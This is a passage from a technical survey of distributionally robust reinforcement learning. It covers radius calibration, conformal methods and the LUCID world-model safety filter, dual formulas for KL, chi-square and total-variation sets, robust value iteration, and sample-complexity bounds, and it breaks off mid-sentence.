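When the radius covers the gap between a simulator and a real machine, it has to come from knowledge of the machine. Suppose the motor can produce up to 10 per cent less force than nominal, according to its data sheet. The engineer simulates one push with the nominal motor and one with the weakest, repeats this from many states, and finds that the cart's speed after the push differs by at most 0.02 metres per second. This difference can be used directly as an optimal transport radius. For a KL ball, the radius is d²/(2σ²), where d is the difference in speed and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the speed. This gives 0.5 if σ is 0.02 and 2 if σ is 0.01.

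The conversion loses information. According to the data sheet, the motor may be weak, but a ball of this radius also allows a motor that is too strong, or one that is weak at one angle and strong at the next. Varying the physical parameters directly, as in the mixture sets of Li and colleagues, rules out the motor that is too strong.

Another approach is to train a policy at each of several radii and test them all in simulators with altered masses and friction. Choosing the radius with the best average score is risky because a policy can score well on average and still do worse than its guarantee in some simulators. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead selects the radius by coverage, which is how often the actual result is at least as good as the value guaranteed by the robust calculation. The method re-solves the problem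 for each candidate radius because a larger radius also changes the decision, so it may not improve coverage.

The paper applies this idea to a purchasing problem, but it can also be applied to the cart. Suppose the test simulators have fall rates between one and three per cent per step. At three per cent the cart's value is 25.2. A radius of 0.01 gives a guaranteed value of 33.6, which is higher, so it fails the test. A radius of 0.02 gives exactly 25.2 and passes. The weakness is that a radius chosen this way will not allow for an effect that is missing from all the test simulators.

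### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a threshold for future ones. Suppose an engineer holds back 99 cases from training and sorts the model's errors on them. For 95 per cent coverage, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least 0.95.

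*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) explains that this works for essentially any predictor and data distribution. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. If the held-out cases come from the real machine, their errors include model mismatch as well as estimation error.

A single threshold may be too large in easy situations and too small in hard ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore trains a radius to vary with the situation and track a high quantile of the forecast error. Separate penalties keep the radius from growing without limit and from collapsing.

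### LUCID: a calibrated set for a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts next states, often in a compressed "latent" representation learned from camera images. Latent coordinates have no physical units, so a radius can't be taken from a data sheet. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary distance is misleading in latent space. A latent state close to the predicted one may be physically impossible to reach. The network may also assign high probability to latent states unlike anything in its training data that match no real situation. An adversary searching for the worst next state will exploit such states.

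The LUCID method imposes two conditions on the adversary. First, the altered next-state distribution must lie within a KL radius of the predicted one. Training the world model already minimises the KL divergence between its prediction and the encoding of the next image, so measuring this divergence on held-out data shows how wrong the predictions usually are. Second, the altered distribution must put very little probability on out-of-distribution states, which a separate detector identifies by how much they differ from the training data.

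Conformal prediction sets the KL radius and the detector's threshold. The steps of a trajectory depend on one another, so their errors are not exchangeable. Seo and Bajcsy therefore take the largest error in each held-out trajectory and use a high quantile of these maxima. With at least the chosen probability, all the errors in a new trajectory from the same source then stay within the threshold.

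They first tested the set on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular area, a task in which they could compute the unsafe states exactly. In one version a disturbance shifts the car's position, and in the other it randomly reverses the steering. They calibrated on 1,000 trajectories and allowed a miss rate of one per cent.

| Uncertainty set | Position: unsafe states missed | Position: false alarms | Steering: unsafe states missed | Steering: false alarms |
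|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated KL radius | 27.1% | 0.1% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| LUCID as calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Double the calibrated KL radius | 0.7% | 73.3% | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| No out-of-distribution detector | 0.0% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Euclidean distance instead of KL | 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

With Gaussian predictions, doubling the KL radius allows the mean to shift only 41 per cent further. In the position test, this raised false alarms from 2.3 to 73.3 per cent.

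In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. Different kinds of tape changed the spatula's friction, which the robot could not observe. Seo and Bajcsy trained the world model on 900 human-controlled trajectories and calibrated the set on 50 others.

In one experiment, LUCID served as a safety filter that overrides an action when the worst case leads to failure. The researchers replayed 50 recorded trajectories, 20 successful and 30 failed, on each of three surfaces, and the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent. In another, a policy proposed eight action sequences and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome under LUCID's worst case. With 20 trials per method, successes rose from 7 (35 per cent) to 14 (70 per cent). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would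 still occur about 6 per cent of the time.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a world model in a similar way. A network learns the shape of the error region around each prediction, conformal prediction sets the region's scale, and another calibrated set marks where the model has enough data.

### What the calibration guarantees

LUCID's guarantee holds on average over trajectories. If two per cent of trajectories involve an oily spatula, the set can fail on all of them and still have 98 per cent coverage.

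The number of trajectories also limits the guarantee. With 50, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about two per cent, and that requires using the largest of the 50 errors as the threshold. Coverage also depends on which 50 trajectories the researchers happened to collect. By a formula in Seo and Bajcsy's appendix, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that coverage is at least 94 per cent.

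The guarantee no longer holds when the deployment distribution differs from the calibration distribution. A new spatula coating would cause such a shift, and so can the robust policy, because its actions lead to states that the calibration runs rarely visited. The detector doesn't solve this problem, because its calibration limits how often it rejects familiar states but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. Seo and Bajcsy add that the adversary cannot produce outcomes the world model never learned to represent. They also enforce both conditions through penalties, so the adversary can sometimes violate them.

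If the shift is moderate, a larger threshold can restore coverage. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that assumes a bound on the divergence between the calibration and deployment distributions. For example, if they differ by at most 0.03 in total variation, a threshold with 98 per cent coverage in calibration keeps at least 95 per cent in deployment. But choosing that bound is the same problem as choosing how large a deviation to allow.

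### Signs of a wrong radius

If the radius is too small, held-out transitions from the real system fall outside the set more often than intended, or the policy's return in plausible test conditions is lower than its robust value. Robust training may also produce the same policy and value as ordinary training, in which case it helps to raise the radius and train again. If the value still doesn't change, the set probably has the wrong shape. For example, if the pole never falls in the simulator, a KL ball around that simulator contains no models in which it falls, however large the radius.

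If the radius is too large, the robust value approaches the lowest possible value and every action looks equally bad. In the example with a one per cent fall rate, a KL radius of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, lets the adversary make a fall certain at every step. The robust value is then 1, and increasing the radius further does not change it.

In tests, an oversized set typically produces few failures and almost no successes. Seo and Bajcsy simulated an arm that tips one block onto another, with 2,000 runs per policy. Without the out-of-distribution detector, one policy failed in 11 per cent of runs and never succeeded. With the full method, it failed in 24 per cent and succeeded in 63 per cent. Comparing failure rates alone would therefore favour the version that never succeeded. A policy that still works may also lose reward if the radius is too large, as in a radius sweep by Herremans and colleagues.

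### The charge of over-conservatism

The most common objection to robust training is that it makes policies too cautious. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025), which studies problems without sequences of states, calls this the primary downside of distributionally robust methods and attributes it to the size of their uncertainty sets. Chen and colleagues say the same of RAMBO, an earlier method that trains a policy against an adversarial model.

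Suppose the controller can also park the cart for a guaranteed total of 20 points. With a radius of 0.05, balancing has a robust value of 14.4, so the robust policy parks. If the real fall rate is the nominal one per cent, parking earns about 30 points less than balancing would.

A robust policy is too conservative when it performs worse on systems that could plausibly occur. A low robust value alone does not show this. Without the option to park, for example, the controller would balance the pole in the same way at every radius, and only the guaranteed value would fall as the radius grew. A low guarantee can even be useful, since Petrik and Russell note that it may lead people to collect more data or keep their existing policy.

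Defenders also reply that much of the excess caution comes from badly built sets or poor optimisation. In the car experiment, LUCID had few false alarms until the radius was doubled or the detector removed, which supports the point about sets. Chen and colleagues attribute RAMBO's caution partly to its training procedure, which alternates between updating the policy and the model and ignores how the worst model depends on the policy.

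Good calibration does not fully remove this drawback. In another simulated test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human trajectories under 20 different physical settings. LUCID cut failures from 47 to 11 per cent, but successes only rose from 33 to 34 per cent because most of the prevented failures became runs that never finished the task. That trade is worthwhile if a failure breaks the robot, but not if it only means someone has to pick up a block.

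*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes a more radical approach and gives up deliberate pessimism when learning from fixed data. It also shows that several pessimistic methods amount to robust planning with particular uncertainty sets, or to a softer version of it, so the objection still applies if one of these methods is replaced with another.

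An engineer can also start from the result instead of the radius. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* includes a target-oriented method, which measures how badly a decision can miss a chosen target as errors grow. In the parking example, balancing beats parking until the radius reaches 0.03, which corresponds to a fall rate of four per cent per step. An engineer who cannot name a radius may still be able to judge whether the real cart could fall that often.

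## Computing the worst case and planning with it

To use the robust Bellman equation, a planner must find the lowest expected next value at every state and action. Dual forms reduce this to a search over one or two numbers.

Suppose that after a push on the cart, the pole is nearly upright (value 10), leaning (value 8) or fallen (value 0), with nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal mean is then 8.2. The adversary has a radius of 0.1.

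### The KL dual, step by step

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derived the KL form for both discrete and continuous distributions. They maximise a cost, so the signs below are opposite to theirs. E₀ is the average under the nominal distribution p₀.

1. Write the adversary's distribution as a reweighting of the nominal one, with weights L(s′) = p(s′)/p₀(s′). The expected next value becomes E₀[L·V] and the constraint becomes E₀[L·log L] ≤ ρ. The weights must be non-negative and average to 1.
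2. Replace the constraint with a price β. The adversary may now use any weights, but it pays β for each unit of divergence above ρ and earns β for each unit below. It minimises E₀[L·V] + β·(E₀[L·log L] − ρ).
3. Set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives V(s′) + β·(log L(s′) + 1) = λ, where the constant λ keeps the average weight at 1. The solution is L(s′) = e^(−V(s′)/β) / E₀[e^(−V/β)], so the adversary shifts probability exponentially towards low values.
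4. Put these weights back into the objective. The terms in V cancel, leaving −β·log E₀[e^(−V/β)] − β·ρ.
5. Choose β. Any distribution inside the set has a divergence of at most ρ, so the price can only lower its total. The expression in step 4 is therefore a lower bound on the worst case for every β, and the largest of these bounds is the most useful. Hu and Hong prove that it is exact.

The result is

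worst-case mean = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β·log E₀[e^(−V/β)] − β·ρ }.

In the example, the best β is about 8.16, which gives weights of 0.74 for the upright pole, 0.95 for the leaning one and 2.52 for the fallen one. Multiplying the nominal probabilities by these weights gives 0.370, 0.378 and 0.252, and the mean under this new distribution is 6.72.

The dual variable β is also the rate at which the worst-case mean falls as the radius ρ grows. Raising ρ from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the worst-case mean by about 0.08, which is β times the increase in ρ.

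β is easy to find because the expression has a single peak. Iyengar showed that the best β lies between zero and the range of the values divided by ρ. That upper limit is 100 here, so halving the interval ten times locates β to within 0.1. Each halving takes one pass over the next states.

### Total variation and chi-square

With total variation, the adversary's best move is obvious without any calculus. It takes probability ρ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst one. Moving 0.1 from "upright" to "fallen" gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a mean of 7.20. Shi and colleagues write the same thing as a search over one number α:

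worst-case mean = max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − ρ·(α − V_min) }.

Here V_min is the lowest value of any state, and α is the highest value that still has some probability after the adversary has shifted probability away from the best states. At ρ = 0.1 some probability remains on the value 10, so α = 10 and the formula gives 8.2 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.2. At ρ = 0.6 the adversary removes all the probability on 10 and some on 8, so α = 8 and the worst-case mean is 7.2 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.4.

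For chi-square, the constraint limits the average of (L − 1)² to ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weights that satisfy this limit can lower the mean by at most √(ρ·Var), where Var is the nominal variance of the next value. The weights that achieve this fall in a straight line as the value rises:

L(s′) = 1 − √(ρ/Var)·(V(s′) − E₀[V]).

The variance in the example is 8.36, so the worst-case mean is 8.2 − √0.836, or about 7.29. The worst-case probabilities are 0.402, 0.409 and 0.190.

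At a large enough radius, the straight line would give the best states negative weights. In the example this happens above ρ = 2.58. The complete formula prevents it by capping the values at α, as with total variation:

worst-case mean = max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − √(ρ·Var(min(V, α))) }.

### One template for every φ-divergence

All three formulas come from the same calculation. For a divergence E₀[φ(L)] with a convex φ, the adversary has one price β for the divergence and another, η, for the requirement that the weights average to 1. Minimising separately over each weight gives

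worst-case mean = max over β ≥ 0 and η of { η − β·ρ − β·E₀[φ*((η − V)/β)] },

where φ*(y) is the largest value of t·y − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the general duality to a 2017 paper by Shapiro.

For KL, φ(t) = t·log t − t + 1 and φ*(y) = e^y − 1. The best η is −β·log E₀[e^(−V/β)], and substituting it recovers the formula with β alone. For chi-square, φ(t) = (t − 1)². For total variation, φ(t) = |t − 1|/2, and the calculation must also include next states that have zero probability under the nominal model, which is why V_min is taken over the whole state space.

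### Equal radii, unequal protection

| Set, radius 0.1 | Probability of 10 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 0 | Worst-case mean | Radius that would give 7.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 8.20 | – |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 7.20 | 0.100 |
| Chi-square | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 7.29 | 0.120 |
| KL | 0.370 | 0.378 | 0.252 | 6.72 | 0.049 |

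Here, a KL radius of about half the size is enough to match total variation. The difference between the sets can change the policy. Suppose a second action earns the same reward and leads, in the nominal model, to a state worth 7 with certainty. With the KL set, the planner prefers the second action, because a KL adversary cannot alter a certain outcome and 7 is more than the first action's worst-case value of 6.72. With the chi-square set, it prefers the first action, whose worst-case value is 7.29. It also prefers the first action with total variation, because that adversary can make the pole fall after the second action too, which cuts the second action's value to 6.3.

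No fixed conversion between radii works for every state. If the next value is 10 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise, a radius of 0.1 lowers the mean from 9.99 to 8.99 with total variation, 9.63 with KL and 9.89 with chi-square. Total variation now lowers the mean the most, because its adversary can add 0.1 to the probability of a 0, however small that probability is.

### Robust value iteration

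With a fast way to compute the worst-case mean, planning looks almost the same as before:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state and action, compute the worst-case mean w(s,a) of the current V from the dual form, and set Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·w(s,a).
3. Set the new V(s) to the largest Q(s,a) over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
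5. In each state, output the action with the largest Q(s,a).

Steps 2 and 3 together form the robust Bellman operator. The procedure converges because applying this operator to any two value functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, which makes the operator a contraction. Iyengar's proof, in outline, is as follows.

Suppose two value functions U and V differ by at most D in any state. Fix a state and action, and let p be the worst distribution for V. The adversary could also choose p against U, so the worst-case mean of U is at most the mean of U under p. That mean is at most D above the mean of V under p, which is the worst-case mean of V. The worst-case mean of U is therefore at most D above that of V, and swapping the two functions gives the same limit in the other direction. Multiplying by γ reduces the limit to γ·D, and adding the reward doesn't change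 it because the reward is the same for both functions. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase it either, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most γ·D entry by entry, so do their maxima.

The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and each sweep multiplies the distance to it by at most γ. With (s,a)-rectangularity, that fixed point is the best robust value. In the hinge example, which lacks this property, the sweeps would still converge, but to 80 instead of the true value of 90.

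The worst-case means can be computed approximately. If each is off by at most δ, the final values change by at most γ·δ/(1−γ), or 99δ at γ = 0.99. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore compute each mean to within (1−γ)·ε/(2γ), which keeps the resulting error in the final values to at most ε/2.

### What a sweep costs

An ordinary sweep takes about S²·A operations for S states and A actions, since each of the S·A expectations is a sum over S next states. For chi-square and total variation, Iyengar sorts the next states by value and then finds α in a single pass, which takes on the order of S·log S operations per state-action pair. When rewards do not depend on the next state, one sort is enough for the whole sweep, which then takes on the order of S²·A operations. For KL, the number of operations is S²·A times the number of halvings.

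Iyengar timed the chi-square version on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9. Robust and ordinary value iteration both needed just over 150 sweeps. The robust runs took 8.2 to 8.9 seconds, roughly double the ordinary runs' time of about 4.7 seconds, whatever the size of the uncertainty set.

For s-rectangular sets, *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) solves the game in each state by guessing the state's value and computing how much divergence the adversary needs to lower every action's value to that guess. If the total exceeds the budget, the guess is too low. Ignoring the dependence on tolerances, each sweep takes on the order of S²·A·log A operations for KL and S²·A·log S for chi-square. A general-purpose solver takes at least on the order of S^4.5·A, which is millions of times more for 1,000 states.

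Policy iteration is the main alternative to value iteration. It computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and stops when no action changes. In Iyengar's tests, it took about three rounds and was somewhat faster than robust value iteration.

Recent theoretical work studies whether robust Markov decision processes (MDPs) can be solved in "strongly polynomial" time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor if the set limits the largest change in any single probability. For sets bounded by general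 linear constraints, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a version that is polynomial at a fixed discount factor but not strongly polynomial, because it solves a linear program for every state and action in each round. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a strongly polynomial algorithm for the general case would also provide one for linear programming, and whether one exists is a famous open problem.

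The extra computation improved worst-case performance in Iyengar's tests on problems in which the only decision is when to stop. These problems had 100 or 200 states and used KL sets at 95 per cent confidence. The robust policies earned about 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary policies on the nominal model, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. He suggests that the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states. This evidence is weak because it comes from three simulation runs and measures the worst case over the same set the robust policy was built for.

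### Why one sampled next state is not enough

The planning described so far uses known nominal probabilities, which model-free methods never estimate. Q-learning, for instance, draws one next state s′ from the simulator and moves Q(s,a) a small step towards r(s,a) + γ·V(s′). This works because an ordinary mean is linear in the probabilities. In the example, each draw gives a V(s′) of 10, 8 or 0, and the expected value is exactly 8.2.

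The worst-case mean is not linear in the nominal distribution, so averaging it over single-draw estimates gives the wrong value. An estimate from a single draw puts all its probability on one next state, s′. KL and chi-square adversaries cannot add new next states, so the worst-case mean is V(s′). This averages 8.2 over draws, whereas the correct value with KL is 6.72. The learner would be running ordinary, non-robust Q-learning, and this would not be visible in its output. With total variation and a known V_min of 0, the average is 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38 instead of 7.20.

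More samples reduce the bias but do not remove it. With two draws per update, the average KL estimate is 7.66. The bias is always optimistic because, for any φ-divergence, the worst-case mean is a convex function of the nominal distribution. By Jensen's inequality, its average over noisy estimates of that distribution is at least its value at the true distribution.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, remove the bias by randomising the number of samples. For each update, the algorithm works as follows:

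1. Draw a random whole number n, which equals 0 with probability 5/8, 1 with probability 15/64, and so on, each probability being 3/8 of the one before.
2. Draw 2^(n+1) next states and compute the worst-case mean from all of them.
3. Compute it again from each half of the sample, and subtract the average of these two results from the result for the full sample.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of having drawn that n, and add V(s′) for the first next state.

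On average, the difference for n = 0 equals the change in the estimate when going from one sample to two, which is 7.66 − 8.20 = −0.54 in the example. The difference for n = 1 gives the change from two samples to four, and so on. Dividing each difference by the probability of its n makes it count fully on average, so adding them all to 8.20 gives 6.72. An update needs five next states on average. In an earlier version of the method, large values of n were so likely that the expected number of next states was infinite.

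The estimates are noisy because rare draws with a large n are divided by a small probability. The proof that they are unbiased requires 1 − e^(−ρ) to be at most half the smallest non-zero transition probability. In the example this means ρ ≤ 0.051, so the proof does not cover a radius of 0.1. Wang and colleagues regard the limit as technical, and their inventory experiment converged at a radius of 0.5, well beyond it.

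Other methods leave a small bias. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) caps n so that no update needs an enormous sample. Drawing many samples for every update is simpler, but *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) notes that the number usually has to grow as a power of 1/ε. Model-based methods reuse one estimated kernel in every sweep. The optimistic bias remains but shrinks as the estimate improves.

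### When the KL dual variable is close to zero

The KL formula divides by β, and the best β can be very small. Hu and Hong show that the best β is exactly zero once ρ reaches log(1/κ), where κ is the nominal probability of the lowest value. In the example, this radius is 2.3, the point at which the adversary can make a fall certain.

β is also small when the next values hardly differ, which is normal for a precise simulator. If the next value is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the best β is s/√(2ρ). With s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.022. For values near 100, the computer then has to evaluate e^(−4,470), which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Subtracting the lowest value from all the others before taking exponentials, and adding it back afterwards, solves this numerical problem.

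The worst case is still hard to estimate from samples. As β falls, the average E₀[e^(−V/β)] depends increasingly on the lowest values of V. At β = 2 in the example, the fallen state accounts for 90 per cent of the average, though it occurs on average only once in ten draws. A sample of 20 next states doesn't include the fallen state 12 per cent of the time, and the estimated worst-case mean is then at least 8, whatever the radius.

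This sensitivity also appears in theoretical guarantees. Ramesh and colleagues' bound on the number of simulator queries for KL sets contains the factor exp((2−γ)/((1−γ)·β₀)), where β₀ is a lower limit on the dual variable. At γ = 0.99, halving β₀ from 20 to 10 multiplies this factor by about 156. The chi-square and total variation formulas contain no such exponential.

Fixing β in advance avoids this problem by replacing the radius with a penalty of fixed weight, like the one Chen and colleagues use. The planner then doesn't need to search, but the amount of divergence the adversary chooses varies from state to state, so the designer can no longer say which set of models the policy is protected against.

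### Where the procedure breaks down

Robust value iteration visits every state and solves a separate problem for each action there. This takes a lot of computation but is conceivable for the 200 million state-action pairs of the cartpole grid. But a robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a grid with 100 points per variable has 10²⁸ states, which is too many to visit.

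The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with a linear model or neural network. Ordinary value iteration then needs only sampled states and next states. The robust version must also learn a function that gives the dual variable for each state and action. If the uncertainty set is defined by total variation, it also needs the lowest value over a state space too large to search completely.

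Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that common classes of functions are not closed under the robust Bellman operator, meaning a sweep can turn a function the model can represent into one it cannot. Suppose the mean and variance of the next value are both linear in the state. An ordinary sweep for a fixed policy then produces another linear function, but a chi-square sweep subtracts √(ρ·Var), and the square root of a linear function is generally not linear. The planner has to replace the result with the nearest function it can represent, which adds error at every sweep.

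## How many samples are needed when states can be listed

Robust value iteration plans with an estimated kernel, so errors in the estimate carry over into the policy. When the states fit in a table, theorists can calculate how many samples are enough to keep the resulting loss below a chosen limit ε.

With a generative model, the learner draws N next states for each of the S·A state-action pairs, estimates the transition kernel from them, and centres the uncertainty set on that estimate. The sample complexity is the total number of samples, N·S·A, needed for the learned policy's robust value to be within ε of the best possible in every state, with high probability.

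An upper bound is a number of samples that suffices for every system with S states and A actions. A lower bound is a number that is too small for at least one such system, whatever algorithm the learner uses. When the two match, theorists call the rate minimax optimal. The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

### The cost without robustness

Chi and colleagues cite a requirement of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for ordinary reinforcement learning. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million samples per state-action pair.

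The cube comes from an argument about variance. Errors build up over about 1/(1−γ) steps, and their sum is roughly

√( number of steps × total variance / N ),

where the total variance adds up how much the next value varies at each step. Since a value can be as large as 1/(1−γ), each step could in principle contribute 1/(1−γ)², which would make N grow with the fourth power of the horizon. But the steps share one limit: their variances add up to the variance of the whole discounted return, which is at most about 1/(1−γ)². Multiplying this by the number of steps gives the cube. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this "total variance technique" to a 2013 proof and adapts it to robust problems.

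### From S² to S

The first upper bounds for robust learning were much larger. For total variation, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) proved an upper bound of S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gave one that also grew as the radius shrank. The known lower bounds grew only in proportion to S, so with millions of states the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of millions. Nobody could tell whether robustness made learning harder or easier.

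The extra factor of S comes from the proofs. The planner computes its value function from the same samples that it uses to estimate the worst case, so the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply. A proof can instead bound the error for every possible value function at once, but a value function is a list of S numbers, and covering all such lists introduces the factor of S. Shi and colleagues avoid this with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the value function with one from an auxiliary problem that ignores the samples from a single state. The auxiliary value function is independent of those samples, so the usual formulas apply to it.

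Their rate for total variation is

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/ρ },

with a matching lower bound. For ρ below 1−γ, this is the ordinary rate, which *Towards Minimax Optimality* had already reached for small sets. Above that, the number of samples falls as the radius grows. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, robust learning takes 100,000 samples per pair, a tenth of what ordinary learning takes.

### Why total variation never needs more samples

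A total variation adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, wherever it is. This limits how much better one state can be than another. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. Rewards are at most 1, so

V_max ≤ 1 + γ·(1−ρ)·V_max + γ·ρ·V_min.

Subtracting V_min from both sides and rearranging gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1/(1 − γ·(1−ρ)).

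In the example, the range is at most 9.2, compared with 100 without an adversary. A good starting state helps for only about 1/ρ steps, because by then the adversary has probably sent the system to the worst state.

The narrower range reduces the total variance. The horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps splits into ρ/(1−γ) stretches of 1/ρ steps, and each stretch adds at most about 1/ρ² to the variance. The total is therefore at most about 1/(ρ(1−γ)), and multiplying it by the number of steps gives the rate above.

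Shi and colleagues conclude that robustness under total variation "comes almost for free". But the reduction in samples depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1 per cent of the range of values in ordinary learning, which is 100, but 11 per cent of the range in robust learning, which is 9.2. Getting within 1 per cent of the robust range takes about 12 million samples per state-action pair, 12 times as many as ordinary learning needs to get within 1 per cent of its own range.

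### Why chi-square and KL are more sensitive to rare events

Chi-square and KL adversaries reweight outcomes that the nominal model already contains, so an error in a small probability becomes a larger error in the worst case. In the cartpole example, suppose a stray bump in the simulator knocks the pole over for good with probability 0.001 per step, and the designer chooses each radius so that the adversary can raise this to about 0.011. 10 falls would occur in 10,000 samples on average, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual.

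| Uncertainty set | True robust value | Estimate after 7 falls | Estimate after 13 falls | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary value) | 91.0 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 4.9 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.01 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 1.4 |
| KL, ρ = 0.0164 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 45.4 | 5.8 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 8.4 |

The total variation adversary adds 0.01 to the probability of a fall, whatever the estimate is. The chi-square adversary adds about √(ρ·p), where p is the estimated probability, so the amount it adds changes with every fall the learner sees. Halving the spread of an estimate takes four times as many samples. The chi-square learner would need about 38 times as many samples as the total variation learner to get an equally precise estimate.

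### Chi-square: up to a horizon more

The 2021 lower bound for chi-square fell as the radius grew, which left open the possibility that robustness made learning easier, as it does with total variation. Shi and colleagues proved that chi-square robustness can make learning harder. At a radius of about 1, it takes SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is more than ordinary learning by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). In the 2024 version of their paper, the upper and lower bounds matched only around that radius.

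Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, list sharper bounds for chi-square robustness, which they credit to Shi and colleagues. Relative to the ordinary rate, the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1−γ) and the lower bound by a factor of 1 + ρ/(1−γ). The two bounds match when ρ is below (1−γ)² or above 1. In between, they differ by at most a factor of √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. Both factors are at least 1, so chi-square robustness never reduces the number of samples needed in the worst case.

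The number of samples also keeps growing with the radius. A chi-square adversary of radius ρ can make an outcome certain if that outcome's nominal probability is at least 1/(1+ρ). The learner must therefore find out whether such an outcome exists. At a radius of 1,000, this takes on the order of 1,000 samples from a single state-action pair.

### KL: the smallest probability matters

A KL adversary can raise the probability of a very rare event more than a chi-square adversary with the same radius can. If the simulated pole falls with probability one in a million, a chi-square adversary with ρ = 0.1 raises this to about 0.0003, while a KL adversary raises it to 0.012. The robust value under KL is then 46, but a learner that has never seen a fall estimates it as 100. The chance of seeing no falls in 100,000 samples is still 90 per cent.

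For this reason, the KL rates contain p∧, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model. The earliest bounds instead contained a factor exponential in 1/(1−γ). The KL dual takes the logarithm of an average of e^(−V/β), and this average can be extremely small when V is as large as 1/(1−γ). A logarithm magnifies errors in small numbers, so proofs that allowed for the smallest conceivable average contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed the extra S for problems with a fixed number of steps but kept the exponential. Other proofs avoid the exponential by using the fact that the adversary cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/p∧, since no probability can exceed 1.

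The table lists the upper bounds for KL, including one by Shi and Chi from 2022. The last column uses γ = 0.99, ε = 1, ρ = 0.1, p∧ = 0.001 and 6.25 million states.

| Work | Samples per state-action pair, times ε² | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S·e^(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ)⁴ | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* | S/(p∧²·(1−γ)⁴) | 6 × 10²⁰ |
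| Shi and Chi | 1/(p∧·ρ·(1−γ)⁴) | 10¹² |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* | 1/(p∧·(1−γ)⁴) | 10¹¹ |
| Wang and colleagues | See below | 7 × 10⁸ |

The fourth bound holds for s-rectangular sets of every radius. The previous bound for those sets grew with the squares of both S and A.

For ρ up to 1, Wang and colleagues multiply the ordinary rate by

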